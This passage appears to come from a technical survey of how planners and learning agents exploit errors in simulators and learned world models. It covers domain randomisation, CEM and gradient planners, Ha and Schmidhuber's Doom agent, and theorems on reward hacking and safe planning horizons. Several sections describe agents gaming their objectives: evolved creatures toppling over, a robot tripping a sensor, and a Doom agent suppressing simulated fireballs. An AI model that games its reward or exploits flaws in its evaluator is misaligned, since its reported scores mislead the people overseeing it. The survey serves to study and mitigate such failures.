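Here $\xi$ holds the settings that vary, such as masses, friction and delays, and $p$ is the distribution they are drawn from. Suppose an exploit earns 10 extra points in the 5 percent of simulators that have the necessary flaw and loses 2 points in the others. On average it changes the score by $0.05 \times 10 - 0.95 \times 2 = -1.4$, so the planner drops it. If the planner had used only one simulator, and that simulator had the flaw, the exploit would have earned 10 points.

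In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. They hoped that with enough variety, the real world would look like one more variation. On real camera images, the network located objects to within 1.5 centimetres, which was accurate enough for a robot to grasp them in clutter. Randomising appearance removes the benefit of relying on a rendering quirk, such as a shade that only one simulated object has, but it does not correct inaccurate friction in the simulator.

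*Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020) summarises later work that also randomised the dynamics, so that a robot arm could push objects to a target. Other researchers fitted the randomisation ranges to real data or made the simulated environments harder as training went on.

Choosing the ranges is difficult. Ranges that are too narrow exclude the real robot, while ranges that are too wide make the policy cautious or, as Jakobi warned, prevent a good policy from emerging. *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (2019) treats this as two nested searches, one that trains a policy for given ranges and another that adjusts the ranges according to how the policy performs in the real environment. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) also adjusts the distribution, using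 only real returns and a method meant to need few of them. Both require time on the real robot, which simulation was supposed to save.

### Learning the part the engine gets wrong

Engineers can also keep the physics engine and replace only its least accurate part with a network trained on real data. Hwangbo and colleagues did this for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Standard mechanics describes its rigid links and good bearings well, but its motors act through springs, and no formula models them accurately enough. They recorded the real motors and trained a small network, the "actuator net", to predict the force each joint would produce in response to its commands. During training, the network supplied the forces and the engine computed how the body moved.

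A policy that depends on instant motor response now fails in the simulator too. The combined simulator still ran about a thousand times faster than real time, although the network used roughly half the computation. No training session took more than eleven hours on one personal computer.

On the real robot, the policy's average forward speed was off by 2.2 percent, 1.1 percentage points more than in simulation. When given random commands, the policy had an average speed error of 0.143 metres per second, compared with 0.231 for the best earlier controller, and used less power. It broke ANYmal's speed record by 25 percent, and another policy enabled the robot to get up after a fall.

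The actuator net is a learned model and can be wrong where it has little training data. But it predicts only how a joint responds to recent commands, so engineers can cover its likely inputs far more thoroughly than those of a network that predicts the whole robot and its surroundings.

ANYmal's motors can measure the force they produce, but cheaper motors often cannot. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation* (Fey, Margolis and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works without these measurements, for an arm mounted on a four-legged robot. The arm's gears lag behind commands and have friction that varies with speed. The researchers recorded about 50 seconds of regular back-and-forth motion for each motor and about five minutes of random motion of all the joints. They then replayed the recorded commands in the physics engine and trained a network to add whatever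 extra force made the simulated joints follow the real ones.

Fey and colleagues needed this accuracy because their rewards were open-ended, such as throwing a ball as far as possible. Many robots instead learn to copy a reference movement, which leaves little room for exploits but also rules out anything better than the reference. With the arm's base fixed, the corrected simulator predicted throwing distance more accurately than the standard methods did, and the real throws went further. They call the original problem "reward hacking", but in the terms used here it was model exploitation, because the throws fell short due to errors in the simulated motors.

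### Transfer in 2026

The strongest recent results combine most of these techniques. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs a real task as a simulation, checks it against the original, and then varies the objects, physics, lighting and camera positions. Policies trained entirely in such simulations each ran for an hour on real robots without human help. Their tasks included plugging in cables, moving test tubes and picking single pencils out of a pile. Cables and cluttered piles are much harder to simulate than a Khepera avoiding cardboard cylinders, because their behavior depends so much on contact.

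World Labs also used simulation to compare policies for passing a cube from one robot hand to the other, with 2,000 simulated trials and 100 real ones for each version. The policies that did better in simulation also did better on the robot. The simulated success rates don't have to be accurate for this comparison if the model gap is about the same for every policy. But with 100 real trials, a success rate near one half is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the real trials can confirm only fairly large differences. A ranking that holds for the tested policies may also fail for one that a planner found by searching the simulator for high scores.

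Transfer is still harder for handling objects than for walking. *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites the remaining sim-to-real gap in manipulation as a reason to train robots in a learned video model instead.

### What randomisation cannot cover

Randomisation only varies the settings an engine already has, so it cannot add an effect that the engine leaves out. If the engine treats a robot's links as perfectly rigid, they will never bend in simulation, however much the masses and friction values vary. Fey and colleagues ran into this problem when throwing and lifting movements broke two of their arm's links and slightly deformed a third. They had to reinforce the arm with aluminium and extra bearings. They also had to add a power limit to the simulator by hand, because the real arm tended to shut down when it drew too much power.

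Random pushes during training, which Fey and colleagues also used, help a little with unknown effects, since the policy learns to recover from forces it can't predict. But if a part can't break in simulation, training doesn't teach the policy to protect it. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that, for a finite or suitably smooth family of simulators, the loss from randomised training grows more slowly than the length of the task. This guarantee is useful only if at least one of those simulators resembles the real robot.

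Randomisation also does not correct a wrong reward. It maximises an average over simulators that all use $\hat R$ instead of $R^*$. The robot in the first section that broke a light beam with its arm would still do so if the floor's friction and the parcel's weight varied. Randomisation may even favour this trick over the intended route around the wall, because a long drive has more chances to go wrong when the floor keeps changing.

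Sims's first walking creatures show the same problem without any physics error. Sims rewarded average speed over ten simulated seconds, and evolution produced tall, rigid towers that fell over, as real towers would, with some turning somersaults to travel further. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before timing began.

Krcah later bred creatures to jump and also had to change the reward. The first reward was the greatest height reached by the creature's centre of gravity, so a tall creature could score well by standing still. Krcah then rewarded how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. This change was not enough, because some creatures evolved into long poles with a heavy head and scored almost ten times better by toppling over so that the foot swung into the air.

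## How planners find the errors of a learned model

A learned model is slightly wrong almost everywhere and badly wrong in places that nobody has identified. A planner still tends to end up in those places because it picks the plan with the highest predicted return, and a high prediction is often the result of a model error.

### The best of many estimates

Suppose a planner compares $N$ plans that would all earn the same return in the real environment. The model's errors in predicting these returns are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The planner picks the plan with the highest predicted return, which here is the one with the largest error in its favour.

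| Plans compared | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overstatement of the winner | 0.85σ | 1.54σ | 2.51σ | 3.24σ |

The overstatement grows slowly, staying below $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, but it keeps growing as the planner adds plans. The same effect occurred with the robot gaits in the previous section, where the errors also favoured no option on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They were writing about decision analysis, where people rank projects by estimates such as expected net present value and are then disappointed by the one they choose.

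If the plans are equally good, the score is wrong but the choice does no harm. Suppose instead that one plan would earn 10, all the others would earn 7, and $\sigma$ is 1. With ten poor plans in the comparison, at least one of them outscores the good plan about one time in ten. With a thousand poor plans, this happens almost six times in ten. The problem shrinks when the true returns are far apart relative to $\sigma$. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) recalculated the expected disappointment and confirmed that it shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

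The overstatement also depends on how independent the errors are. Similar plans pass through similar states, so the model tends to make similar errors about them. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the overstatements in the table are multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At $\rho = 0.9$, the best of a thousand plans looks too good by about $1.0\sigma$ instead of $3.2\sigma$. An error that all plans share doesn't affect which plan is chosen, as Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Search or Scoring?*, but it can still make the reported score badly wrong.

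Most planners use the scores of earlier plans to choose which plans to try next. The cross-entropy method (CEM), a common choice, samples perhaps 300 action sequences from a normal distribution, keeps the 30 that score best in the model, refits the distribution to those 30, and samples again. After 30 rounds it has evaluated 9,000 plans. Each new batch is centred on the best plans from the previous round, including any that scored well because of an error in the model.

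Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran CEM on a navigation task called Wall, in which an agent must pass through a door into another room. CEM planned with a learned model, DINO-WM, which predicts the features that a pretrained vision network would extract from the next image. It searched for plans that minimized the distance between the predicted final features and those of a goal image. After every round, they executed the current plan in the task's own simulator, which stood in for the real environment. The plans reached the goal in 56 percent of problems after 11 rounds, 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60, even though the predicted distance kept falling.

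When two candidate plans differed in predicted cost, their true costs also differed, but by a shrinking share of the predicted difference as the search went on. On average, 85 percent of the predicted difference was real after 10 rounds and 44 percent after 20, so by then CEM was selecting mostly on model error. *When More Planning Hurts* (2026) reports one such decision in a scene of a block-pushing task, where replacing four planning updates with twelve lowered the predicted cost but turned a success into a failure.

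This does not happen with every combination of model, task and planner. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations and counted how often the final plan failed a problem that an earlier plan had solved. The final plan failed 14 to 68 percent of the previously solved problems in seven combinations, and at most 8 percent in the other six.

Not every failed plan exploits the model. Jia and colleagues examined 20 failures on PushT, in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. In 17 of them, the model gave a known solution a lower cost than any of the 900 CEM candidates they had recorded, so the planner would have chosen that solution if it had tried it. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the model's predictions were the problem. When the researchers computed the cost on real outcomes, it separated successes from failures with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is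 perfect. When they computed it on predicted outcomes, the score was 0.54.

Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, kept three models fixed and changed only how CEM samples actions. This reduced failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, so they attribute at least 55 percent of the original failures to the search. They count a failure as a search failure even when the model overrated the plan, provided another planner could have avoided that plan with the same model. The 55 percent therefore includes some model exploitation, and it mainly shows that a better search can reduce failures without a better model.

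### Errors that compound

A model trained to predict one step ahead can predict twenty steps only by taking its own output as the next input. After the first step it works from a state that is already slightly wrong. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest error the model makes in one step from a correct state, and let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which one step of the model can magnify a difference between two starting states. The error $e_h$ after $h$ steps then satisfies

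$$e_{h+1} \le L\,e_h + \epsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_H \le \epsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

when $L$ is not 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the same rate of growth. With a one-step error of 1 centimetre and $L = 1.2$, the limit after 20 steps is 1.87 metres. At $L = 1$ the errors merely add up, to 20 centimetres. At $L = 0.9$ each step shrinks earlier errors, and the total never exceeds 10 centimetres. These are worst cases, but they explain why a model can look excellent one step ahead and be useless at twenty, which limits how far ahead an agent can safely plan.

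Errors can grow more dramatically when one of them produces a state unlike anything in the training data. Talvitie (2017) demonstrates this in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* with Shooter, a small video game in which a spaceship fires at three targets, each with a bullseye that moves from side to side. The model's only input is the current image, which doesn't show which way a bullseye is moving when it is in the centre. Everything else in the game is perfectly predictable. The model with the lowest possible one-step error gets a bullseye wrong, producing an image that the game would never show. Because the model wasn't trained on such images, it makes further errors in the next one, and whole targets disappear within a few steps.

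A different model of the same kind makes the same one-step errors but recovers from them. Talvitie runs this model and the game side by side with the same actions, and trains the model to predict the game's next image from the flawed image the model itself generated. This works only if the game is deterministic. If the next state depends on a coin flip, the model may sample tails when the game comes up heads, and the training then penalizes even a perfect model.

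Predicting in a compressed representation can also slow the growth of prediction errors, according to *SkyJEPA* (2026), which compares this approach with predicting a quadrotor's state directly. But *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* concludes that no current remedy eliminates compounding errors.

Compounded errors can lower a predicted return as easily as raise it, so compounding alone does not favour any plan. But it increases $\sigma$, and because the planner picks the plan with the highest predicted return from many, a larger $\sigma$ makes that prediction overstate the true return by more.

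### Leaving the data behind

So far $\sigma$ has been the same for every plan. In practice, a learned model is more accurate about plans that resemble its training data, which gives unfamiliar plans an advantage. If 100 plans are equally good, but the model's errors have $\sigma = 0.2$ for 90 familiar plans and $\sigma = 2$ for 10 unfamiliar ones, the model overrates the highest-scoring familiar plan by about 0.5 and the highest-scoring unfamiliar plan by about 3.1. The planner picks an unfamiliar plan more than 99% of the time, even though the model is just as likely to underrate such a plan as to overrate it.

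One defence is to forbid actions outside the range of the training data. When Tian and colleagues did this on Wall, the share of solved problems that CEM later lost fell from 52 to 37 percent. On Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, the share stayed at 16 percent, and only 3 percent of actions had been out of range before the restriction. The harmful plans combined in-range actions into sequences that the model mispredicted, and no limit on single actions can exclude such sequences.

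Checking whether the predicted outcome looks unfamiliar works no better. Tian and colleagues measured how close the predicted end of each plan was to the nearest training example. For all but one of the Wall plans that failed after an earlier success, the predicted end was as close as a real image would be. The planner had selected these plans because their predicted ends resembled the goal, which is a normal image. So a plan can take the model outside its training data and still end in a prediction that looks ordinary.

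### Gradients and adversarial examples

Sampling planners such as CEM find errors by trial. A gradient-based planner computes how the predicted cost $C$ changes with every number in the plan, and then changes all of them at once in the direction that lowers it:

$$\mathbf{a} \leftarrow \mathbf{a} - \eta\,\nabla_{\mathbf{a}}\,C(\mathbf{a})$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the whole sequence of actions and $\eta$ is the step size. Attackers use the same calculation to fool image classifiers. They change each pixel a little in whichever direction raises the score for a wrong label. The resulting image, called an adversarial example, can look unchanged to a person while the classifier gives it the wrong label with high confidence.

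Small model errors can add up because a plan has many inputs. A PushT plan in DINO-WM consists of 50 numbers. Suppose a tiny change to any one of them can lower the predicted cost by 0.01 without improving the real outcome. If the planner changes all 50 in the right directions, the predicted cost falls by 0.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, typically shifting the predicted cost by only about 0.07.

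Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, measured the effect on PointMaze, where a ball must reach a point in a maze. They measured the model gap as the difference between the cost in the simulator and the cost in the model. With gradient-based planning, the gap grew during optimisation because the cost in the model fell while the cost in the simulator hardly improved. There was practically no gap with CEM.

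They proposed to train the model against such attacks. Take a recorded step from state $z$ through action $a$ to state $z'$. Their method, adversarial world modelling, looks for small changes $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$ that make the model's prediction as bad as possible, and trains the model $f_\theta$ to predict $z'$ anyway:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a}\big\lVert f_\theta(z+\delta_z,\,a+\delta_a) - z'\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

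One gradient step is enough to find useful changes, so the training takes only about twice as much computation as usual, and it needs no simulator. For comparison, the researchers tried the more obvious remedy of executing the planner's own plans in the simulator and retraining the model on what really happened. The table gives success rates in percent for the first four tasks and, for rope and granular material, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the final shape matched the goal.

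| Task | Gradient planner, original model | Gradient planner, adversarial training | Gradient planner, retrained on its own plans | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 92 | 76 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 98 | 88 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 96 | 80 | 82 |
| Reacher (two-jointed arm) | 42 | 76 | – | 66 |
| Rope | 18 | 39 | – | 39 |
| Granular material | 74 | 79 | – | 80 |

Adversarial training made gradient-based planning about as good as CEM in a tenth of the time. With only 50 problems per task, most of the differences between the two methods could be due to chance, but the improvement over the original model appears in all six tasks.

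It is harder to say why the more obvious remedy, retraining the model on the planner's own plans, failed. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data is not necessarily the cause of the gap. Their plots show that adversarial training smoothed the cost as a function of the actions and removed many false minima where a gradient planner could get stuck, while retraining hardly changed that function. However, the retraining was a single pass over at most 6,000 trajectories, so longer retraining might work better. Adversarial training is also inherently limited because it teaches the model that slightly different actions have the same result, which is not quite true, and planning got worse when the researchers allowed large changes to the state.

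It is unclear whether planning with gradients is more dangerous than planning by sampling. In Tian and colleagues' tests on Wall, CEM's final plan failed on about half of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. On PointMaze, though, its final plan solved all 50 problems that an earlier plan had solved, which agrees with what Agrawal and colleagues found there. CEM's apparent robustness may therefore depend on the task. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares a gradient-based planner with sampling planners and finds them almost equally optimistic. At a planning horizon of 10 steps, their predicted returns were 2.05 to 2.19 too high, which the paper attributes to a value function trained to be optimistic.

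### Doom inside a neural network

The best-known demonstration of model exploitation is the Doom agent from the first section. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used a level called Take Cover, in which monsters across the room throw fireballs and the agent can only dodge. The reward is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. An average of 750 time steps over 100 games counts as solving the level.

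They recorded 10,000 games played at random and trained two networks on them. One compressed each image into 64 numbers. The other, a recurrent network, kept a running summary of the game so far, called its hidden state, and used it to predict the next compressed image and whether the agent would die. The policy had only 1,088 parameters, which an evolutionary search adjusted so that the agent would survive as long as possible in the game generated by the recurrent network. The agent played the actual game only afterwards.

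In early experiments, the agent kept the simulated monsters from firing. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could move in a way that made the fireball vanish.

Ha and Schmidhuber attribute the ease of this cheating partly to the policy's inputs, which were the compressed image and the recurrent network's entire hidden state. During training, the hidden state also determined what would happen next, so the policy in effect had access to the game engine's memory and could learn movements that pushed that memory towards safe futures. In the actual game, the policy still received the hidden state, but it was only a summary of events, and Doom's own code controlled whether a monster fired.

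To remedy this, the researchers made the simulated game less predictable. The recurrent network outputs a probability distribution over possible next images, and a setting called temperature controls how it samples from them. At low temperatures it almost always picks the most likely image, and at higher temperatures it picks unlikely ones more often. The researchers trained a policy at each of five temperatures and tested each policy in 100 actual games. The last column is the simulated score minus the actual score.

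| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the actual game | Model gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

The two policies with nearly perfect simulated scores did worse in the actual game than a random policy, which scores 210. The reward measured survival, which was exactly what the designers wanted, so it did not cause the failure.

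At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the agent did, because a new fireball was never the most likely next event. This is an extreme case of the shared error described at the start of the section. It raised every policy's score alike, so the search did not favor policies that could dodge. The vanishing fireballs, by contrast, helped only policies that moved in the right way.

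At a temperature of 1.15, the simulated game was harder than the real one, and the policy trained in it beat the best score on the public leaderboard, which was 820. Its scores had a standard deviation of 556 across games. At 1.30, the extra randomness made the game too hard to learn well. Anyone who chose among the five policies by simulated score would have picked the worst. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify the best temperature because they could test the policies in the actual game.

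### Accurate predictions, poor plans

Engineers usually judge a learned model by its prediction error on recordings that it did not train on. That is a poor guide to how well an agent will plan with it. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to two separate optimisations:

$$\text{training:}\;\; \max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i) \qquad\qquad \text{planning:}\;\; \max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+T}} \mathbb{E}\sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i,a_i)$$

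Training makes the recorded next states $s'$ as likely as possible under the model and gives each recorded step the same weight. But planning depends on the model's accuracy in the few situations that decide which action looks best, and a model that is very accurate on average can still be wrong in those situations.

Lambert and colleagues showed that changing a model can make its plans much worse without making its predictions less accurate. They started with a good model of cartpole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and changed only its last layer, about 1 percent of its parameters. They searched for values that would make the resulting plans worse, with a large penalty if the model's predictions on held-out data became less accurate. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while prediction accuracy slightly improved. The plans differed visibly at only one moment, when a small change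 in the model's predictions led the planner to choose a different action.

Such a model is unlikely to arise by accident, but ordinary training also produces a mismatch between a model's accuracy and the reward earned by planning with it. The researchers trained 1,000 models of cartpole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot. On data covering the whole range of states, they found no clear relation between accuracy and reward. The relation was stronger on recordings of expert behaviour, which stay close to the states that a good plan visits. Giving these states more weight in training made cartpole easier to learn from little data, but it required knowing the best trajectory in advance.

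Later results with larger visual models are similar. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) finds that, of three versions of a world model tested on a two-room navigation task, the one with the lowest one-step error was the worst at planning over long distances. The versions also differed in how many past frames they used, so their accuracy may not explain the result. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) finds that the intervention that improved prediction the most helped planning the least. It also finds that both prediction and planning are much worse where training data are sparse, so accuracy still matters in the places a plan goes through.

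The model for Wall also had a normal validation error despite its flaw. Tian and colleagues traced the flaw to the training data, in which the agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, so it underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent's position, and the planner exploited this with actions that were too large. After the researchers corrected the labels and retrained the model briefly, the success rate rose from 39 to 82 percent.

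### Rewards on impossible states

A learned model can also make a correct reward function fail. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) again uses Shooter, but with bullseyes that stay still. The agent loses 1 point for each shot and gains 10 for a hit, or 20 for a hit on the bullseye. The game draws a different explosion for each kind of hit, so a programmer can write a reward function that looks for those explosions and is always correct in the actual game.

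The model predicts each pixel from a small area around it, too small to include both the top of a target and the bullet underneath. When a simulated bullet hits, the model therefore produces a garbled explosion that never occurs in the game. This image doesn't match the explosions that the reward function is written to detect, so the hit produces no reward. As a result, firing only lowers the total reward in the planner's rollouts.

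In this case the reward is too low, but it could just as well be too high. A reward function can be correct for every state that occurs and still return any number for a state that never does. Suppose the parcel robot from the first section gets its reward from a network that correctly classifies every real picture of the destination by whether the parcel is there. After a few steps, the robot's learned model predicts a blur that is part parcel and part floor. The network's training pictures included no such blurs, and for some blurs its output will be close to 1. A planner that searches for high reward will favour the actions that lead to them.

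A learned model can predict blurred pictures that never occur in the real environment, and the reward function may score them wrongly. An exact simulator never produces such pictures, so its reward function only has to be right about states that can really occur. With a learned model, a planner can exploit an error in the dynamics and an omission in the reward's definition at the same time. The reward gap is still zero for every policy, because the proxy reward and the intended objective agree in the real environment, so the false score falls entirely within the model gap. However, testing the reward function on real pictures would not reveal the problem, and changing its output on the blurred ones would remove the problem without improving the model's predictions.

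False values can also outlast the rollout that produced them. Dyna-style agents train a value function on both real and simulated experience. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and Imani (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, argue that this causes problems when the agent adjusts the value of a real state towards the value of a simulated one. If the simulated state is impossible, its value is arbitrary, and the error then affects the agent's real decisions. They propose running the model backwards from real states to the states that might have preceded them. The agent then adjusts only the values of simulated states, which was more robust to model error in their experiments.

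To fix this, Talvitie trains the reward function on the model's flawed states. The model and the game run side by side with the same actions. If the game is in state $s$ and the model in state $z$, the reward function learns to give $z$ the reward that the game gave in $s$. For example, a garbled explosion in the model earns 20 points if the bullet in the game hit a bullseye.

Talvitie tested this with a simple planner that ran 50 random rollouts of 20 steps after each possible action and chose the action with the best average. With the limited model and the hand-written reward, the planner failed, even when the model had learned to recover from its own errors. When the reward function was also trained on the flawed states, the same planner did about as well as one with a perfect model. Talvitie's guarantee for the method covers only deterministic environments and rollouts whose actions do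 not depend on the state. The reward function is also specific to one flawed model, since another model would make different errors in predicting explosions.

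## How far ahead it is safe to plan

A learned model's errors compound, so an obvious precaution is to plan fewer steps ahead. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes model exploitation and reward hacking in the same mathematical terms, and derives an exact formula for how short the horizon must be to rule out serious mistakes. The formula is hard to use because it depends on the model's worst error.

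### Rankings instead of gaps

The model gap and the reward gap measure how far off a score is. To choose between two policies, though, a planner only needs to know which is better, so the theory is about rankings. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they put some pair of policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, in opposite orders:

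$$J(\pi;M^*,R^*) > J(\pi';M^*,R^*) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi;M^*,\hat R) < J(\pi';M^*,\hat R)$$

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* keeps the reward fixed and varies the dynamics instead. Two transition models are exploitable if, for some pair of policies,

$$J(\pi;M^*,\hat R) > J(\pi';M^*,\hat R) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi;\hat M,\hat R) < J(\pi';\hat M,\hat R)$$

The parcel robot from the first section shows both kinds of reversal. The proxy reward ranks the sensor trick above the honest route (a hack), and the learned model ranks the plan through the wall above that same route (an exploit).

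Skalse and colleagues use a cleaning robot to show how easily a reversal arises. Suppose a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen are each worth 1 point. A reward that leaves out the kitchen is safe, because it treats some unequal results as equal but never ranks a worse result above a better one. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, since it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A reward that gives every room the same points is safe if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points. It stops being safe if the kitchen is worth 3, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the other two rooms together but still earns a lower reward.

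Ties don't count as reversals, so a model that predicts the same return for every policy counts as unexploitable, even though it is useless. The theorems therefore exclude such trivial models, along with models that rank every policy exactly as the real environment does.

### Why reversals are unavoidable

Most policies choose actions with probabilities that can change by small amounts. A set of policies contains an open subset if it includes some policy and every policy close enough to it. Apart from the cases just set aside, any two reward functions produce a reversal on such a set, and so do any two transition models.

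The proof is simplest for an agent that may toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow either the best policy or the worst. Suppose the model and the environment never rank two policies in opposite orders, so that they share a best and a worst policy. As the coin's weight shifts towards the best policy, the expected return rises steadily in both. Any other policy therefore has the same expected return as some weighting of the coin in the model, and as some weighting in the environment. If those two weightings differed, a weighting halfway between them would have a higher return than the policy in one and a lower return in the other, which is a reversal and contradicts the assumption. So the two weightings must always be the same, and the model must rank all policies as the environment does.

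Skalse and colleagues made this argument for rewards. It also applies to models because, under any dynamics, the expected return from choosing between two policies by coin toss is a weighted average of the two policies' expected returns.

For agents without a coin, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, the proof looks at small changes to a policy. The policy's return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so it varies smoothly. If some small change raises the return in the model and lowers it in the environment, then a step in that direction and a step in the opposite direction give two policies that the two returns rank in opposite orders. To avoid this, both returns must rise fastest in the same direction. If they do so throughout even a small open region, the two rankings must agree everywhere, because the returns are ratios of polynomials.

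Considering only good policies doesn't rule out exploitability, because the policies within any fixed margin of the best one contain an open subset. So do the policies that almost always take the same action in a given state. In practice, then, nearly every learned model is exploitable in this strict sense, and it is more useful to ask how large the reversals are.

### Turning an exploit into a hack

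Any exploit can also be described as a hack. The return of a policy is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where the visit count $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. Suppose $\pi$ is really better but the model prefers $\pi'$. Take the visit counts of both policies in the real environment and define a new reward, $R' = F^{\pi'} - F^{\pi}$, which pays for whatever $\pi'$ does more often than $\pi$. With the true dynamics and this reward, $\pi'$ beats $\pi$ by the sum of the squared differences in visit counts, which is always positive. A wrong reward under exact rules therefore leads to the same bad choice as the wrong model did. For the parcel robot, this reward would pay for pushing against the wall and charge for going around it.

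The construction reproduces only one wrong comparison, not the whole model, so it can't be used to repair a model by adjusting the reward. It also doesn't work in reverse, because some mistakes caused by a wrong reward can't be reproduced by an error in the dynamics. Suppose a designer wants an agent to press the right-hand button, but the reward pays 1 for each press of the left. Always pressing left then beats always pressing right, whatever happens after each press, so no error in the dynamics could produce this reversal.

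### When the agent has finitely many policies

The theoretical results for rewards are more encouraging when the planner chooses from a finite set, such as a shortlist of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function then has a safe proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Their proof treats the reward as an arrow and each policy as a point given by its visit counts. A policy's return depends on how far along the arrow its point lies. If the arrow turns gradually towards a direction that reverses the ranking of some pair of policies, two policies must tie before any ranking reverses. The arrow at the first tie is a safe proxy, because it no longer separates the tied policies but has not reversed any ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the points must not all lie on one line. If they do, all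 the policies tie at once and the proxy is trivial.

The argument fails for transition models because return is linear in the reward but not in the transitions. Doubling every reward doubles the return. But if an agent earns 1 per step while it stays in a room, and stays with probability $p$ each time, its return is $1/(1-\gamma p)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is 3.6 for $p = 0.8$ and 10 for $p = 1$, but 5.3 for $p = 0.9$, which is below their average of 6.8. Transition probabilities must also be non-negative and sum to 1, so we cannot change a transition model in every direction, as we can a reward function.

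The paper's counterexample for models has two states and three policies. One policy earns 1 in both states, one earns 1 in only one state, and one earns nothing in either. Their order is the same whatever the dynamics, so no model can rank them differently from the environment. This makes the counterexample harmless, but it also means that the kind of safe but imperfect model the theorem would promise does not exist here. The counterexample rules out a general guarantee for models, and the paper leaves open which tasks and finite sets of policies would have one.

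### The safe horizon

Since reversals are almost unavoidable, the paper asks when they stay small. It calls two models ε-exploitable if some pair of policies comes out in opposite orders by more than $\varepsilon$ both times. In other words, the environment prefers $\pi$ by more than $\varepsilon$, and the model prefers $\pi'$ by more than $\varepsilon$. Let every reward lie between 0 and 1. Let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the model's prediction and the truth for any state and action, which is the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. Then no such reversal exists if the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

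$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The proof rests on the simulation lemma, which bounds the model gap. In Kearns and Singh's original version, the bound for a model with correct rewards is $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$. At each step the model can misplace up to $\delta$ of the probability, and each misplaced portion can lose all later reward. The bound counts the same probability as misplaced many times. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.05$ it is 495, although no policy's return can exceed 100.

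*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* instead tracks how much probability the model and the environment still share. After $t$ steps this is at least $(1-\delta)^t$, as if each step carried an extra chance $\delta$ of losing everything. Writing $h$ for the effective horizon, the largest possible error is

$$B = h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}$$

In the same example, this comes to 83. For a reversal of more than $\varepsilon$ in both directions, the errors in the two policies' returns must total more than $2\varepsilon$, so at least one error must exceed $\varepsilon$. That is impossible if $B \le \varepsilon$, and solving $B = \varepsilon$ for $h$ gives the formula for $H$.

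A simpler rule, $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, gives a slightly shorter horizon that is also safe.

| Worst-case error δ | H at ε = 0.1 | H at ε = 1 | H at ε = 10 | Simpler rule at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 11 | 37 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 11 | 33 | 106 | 32 |
| 0.0001 | 32 | 101 | 322 | 100 |

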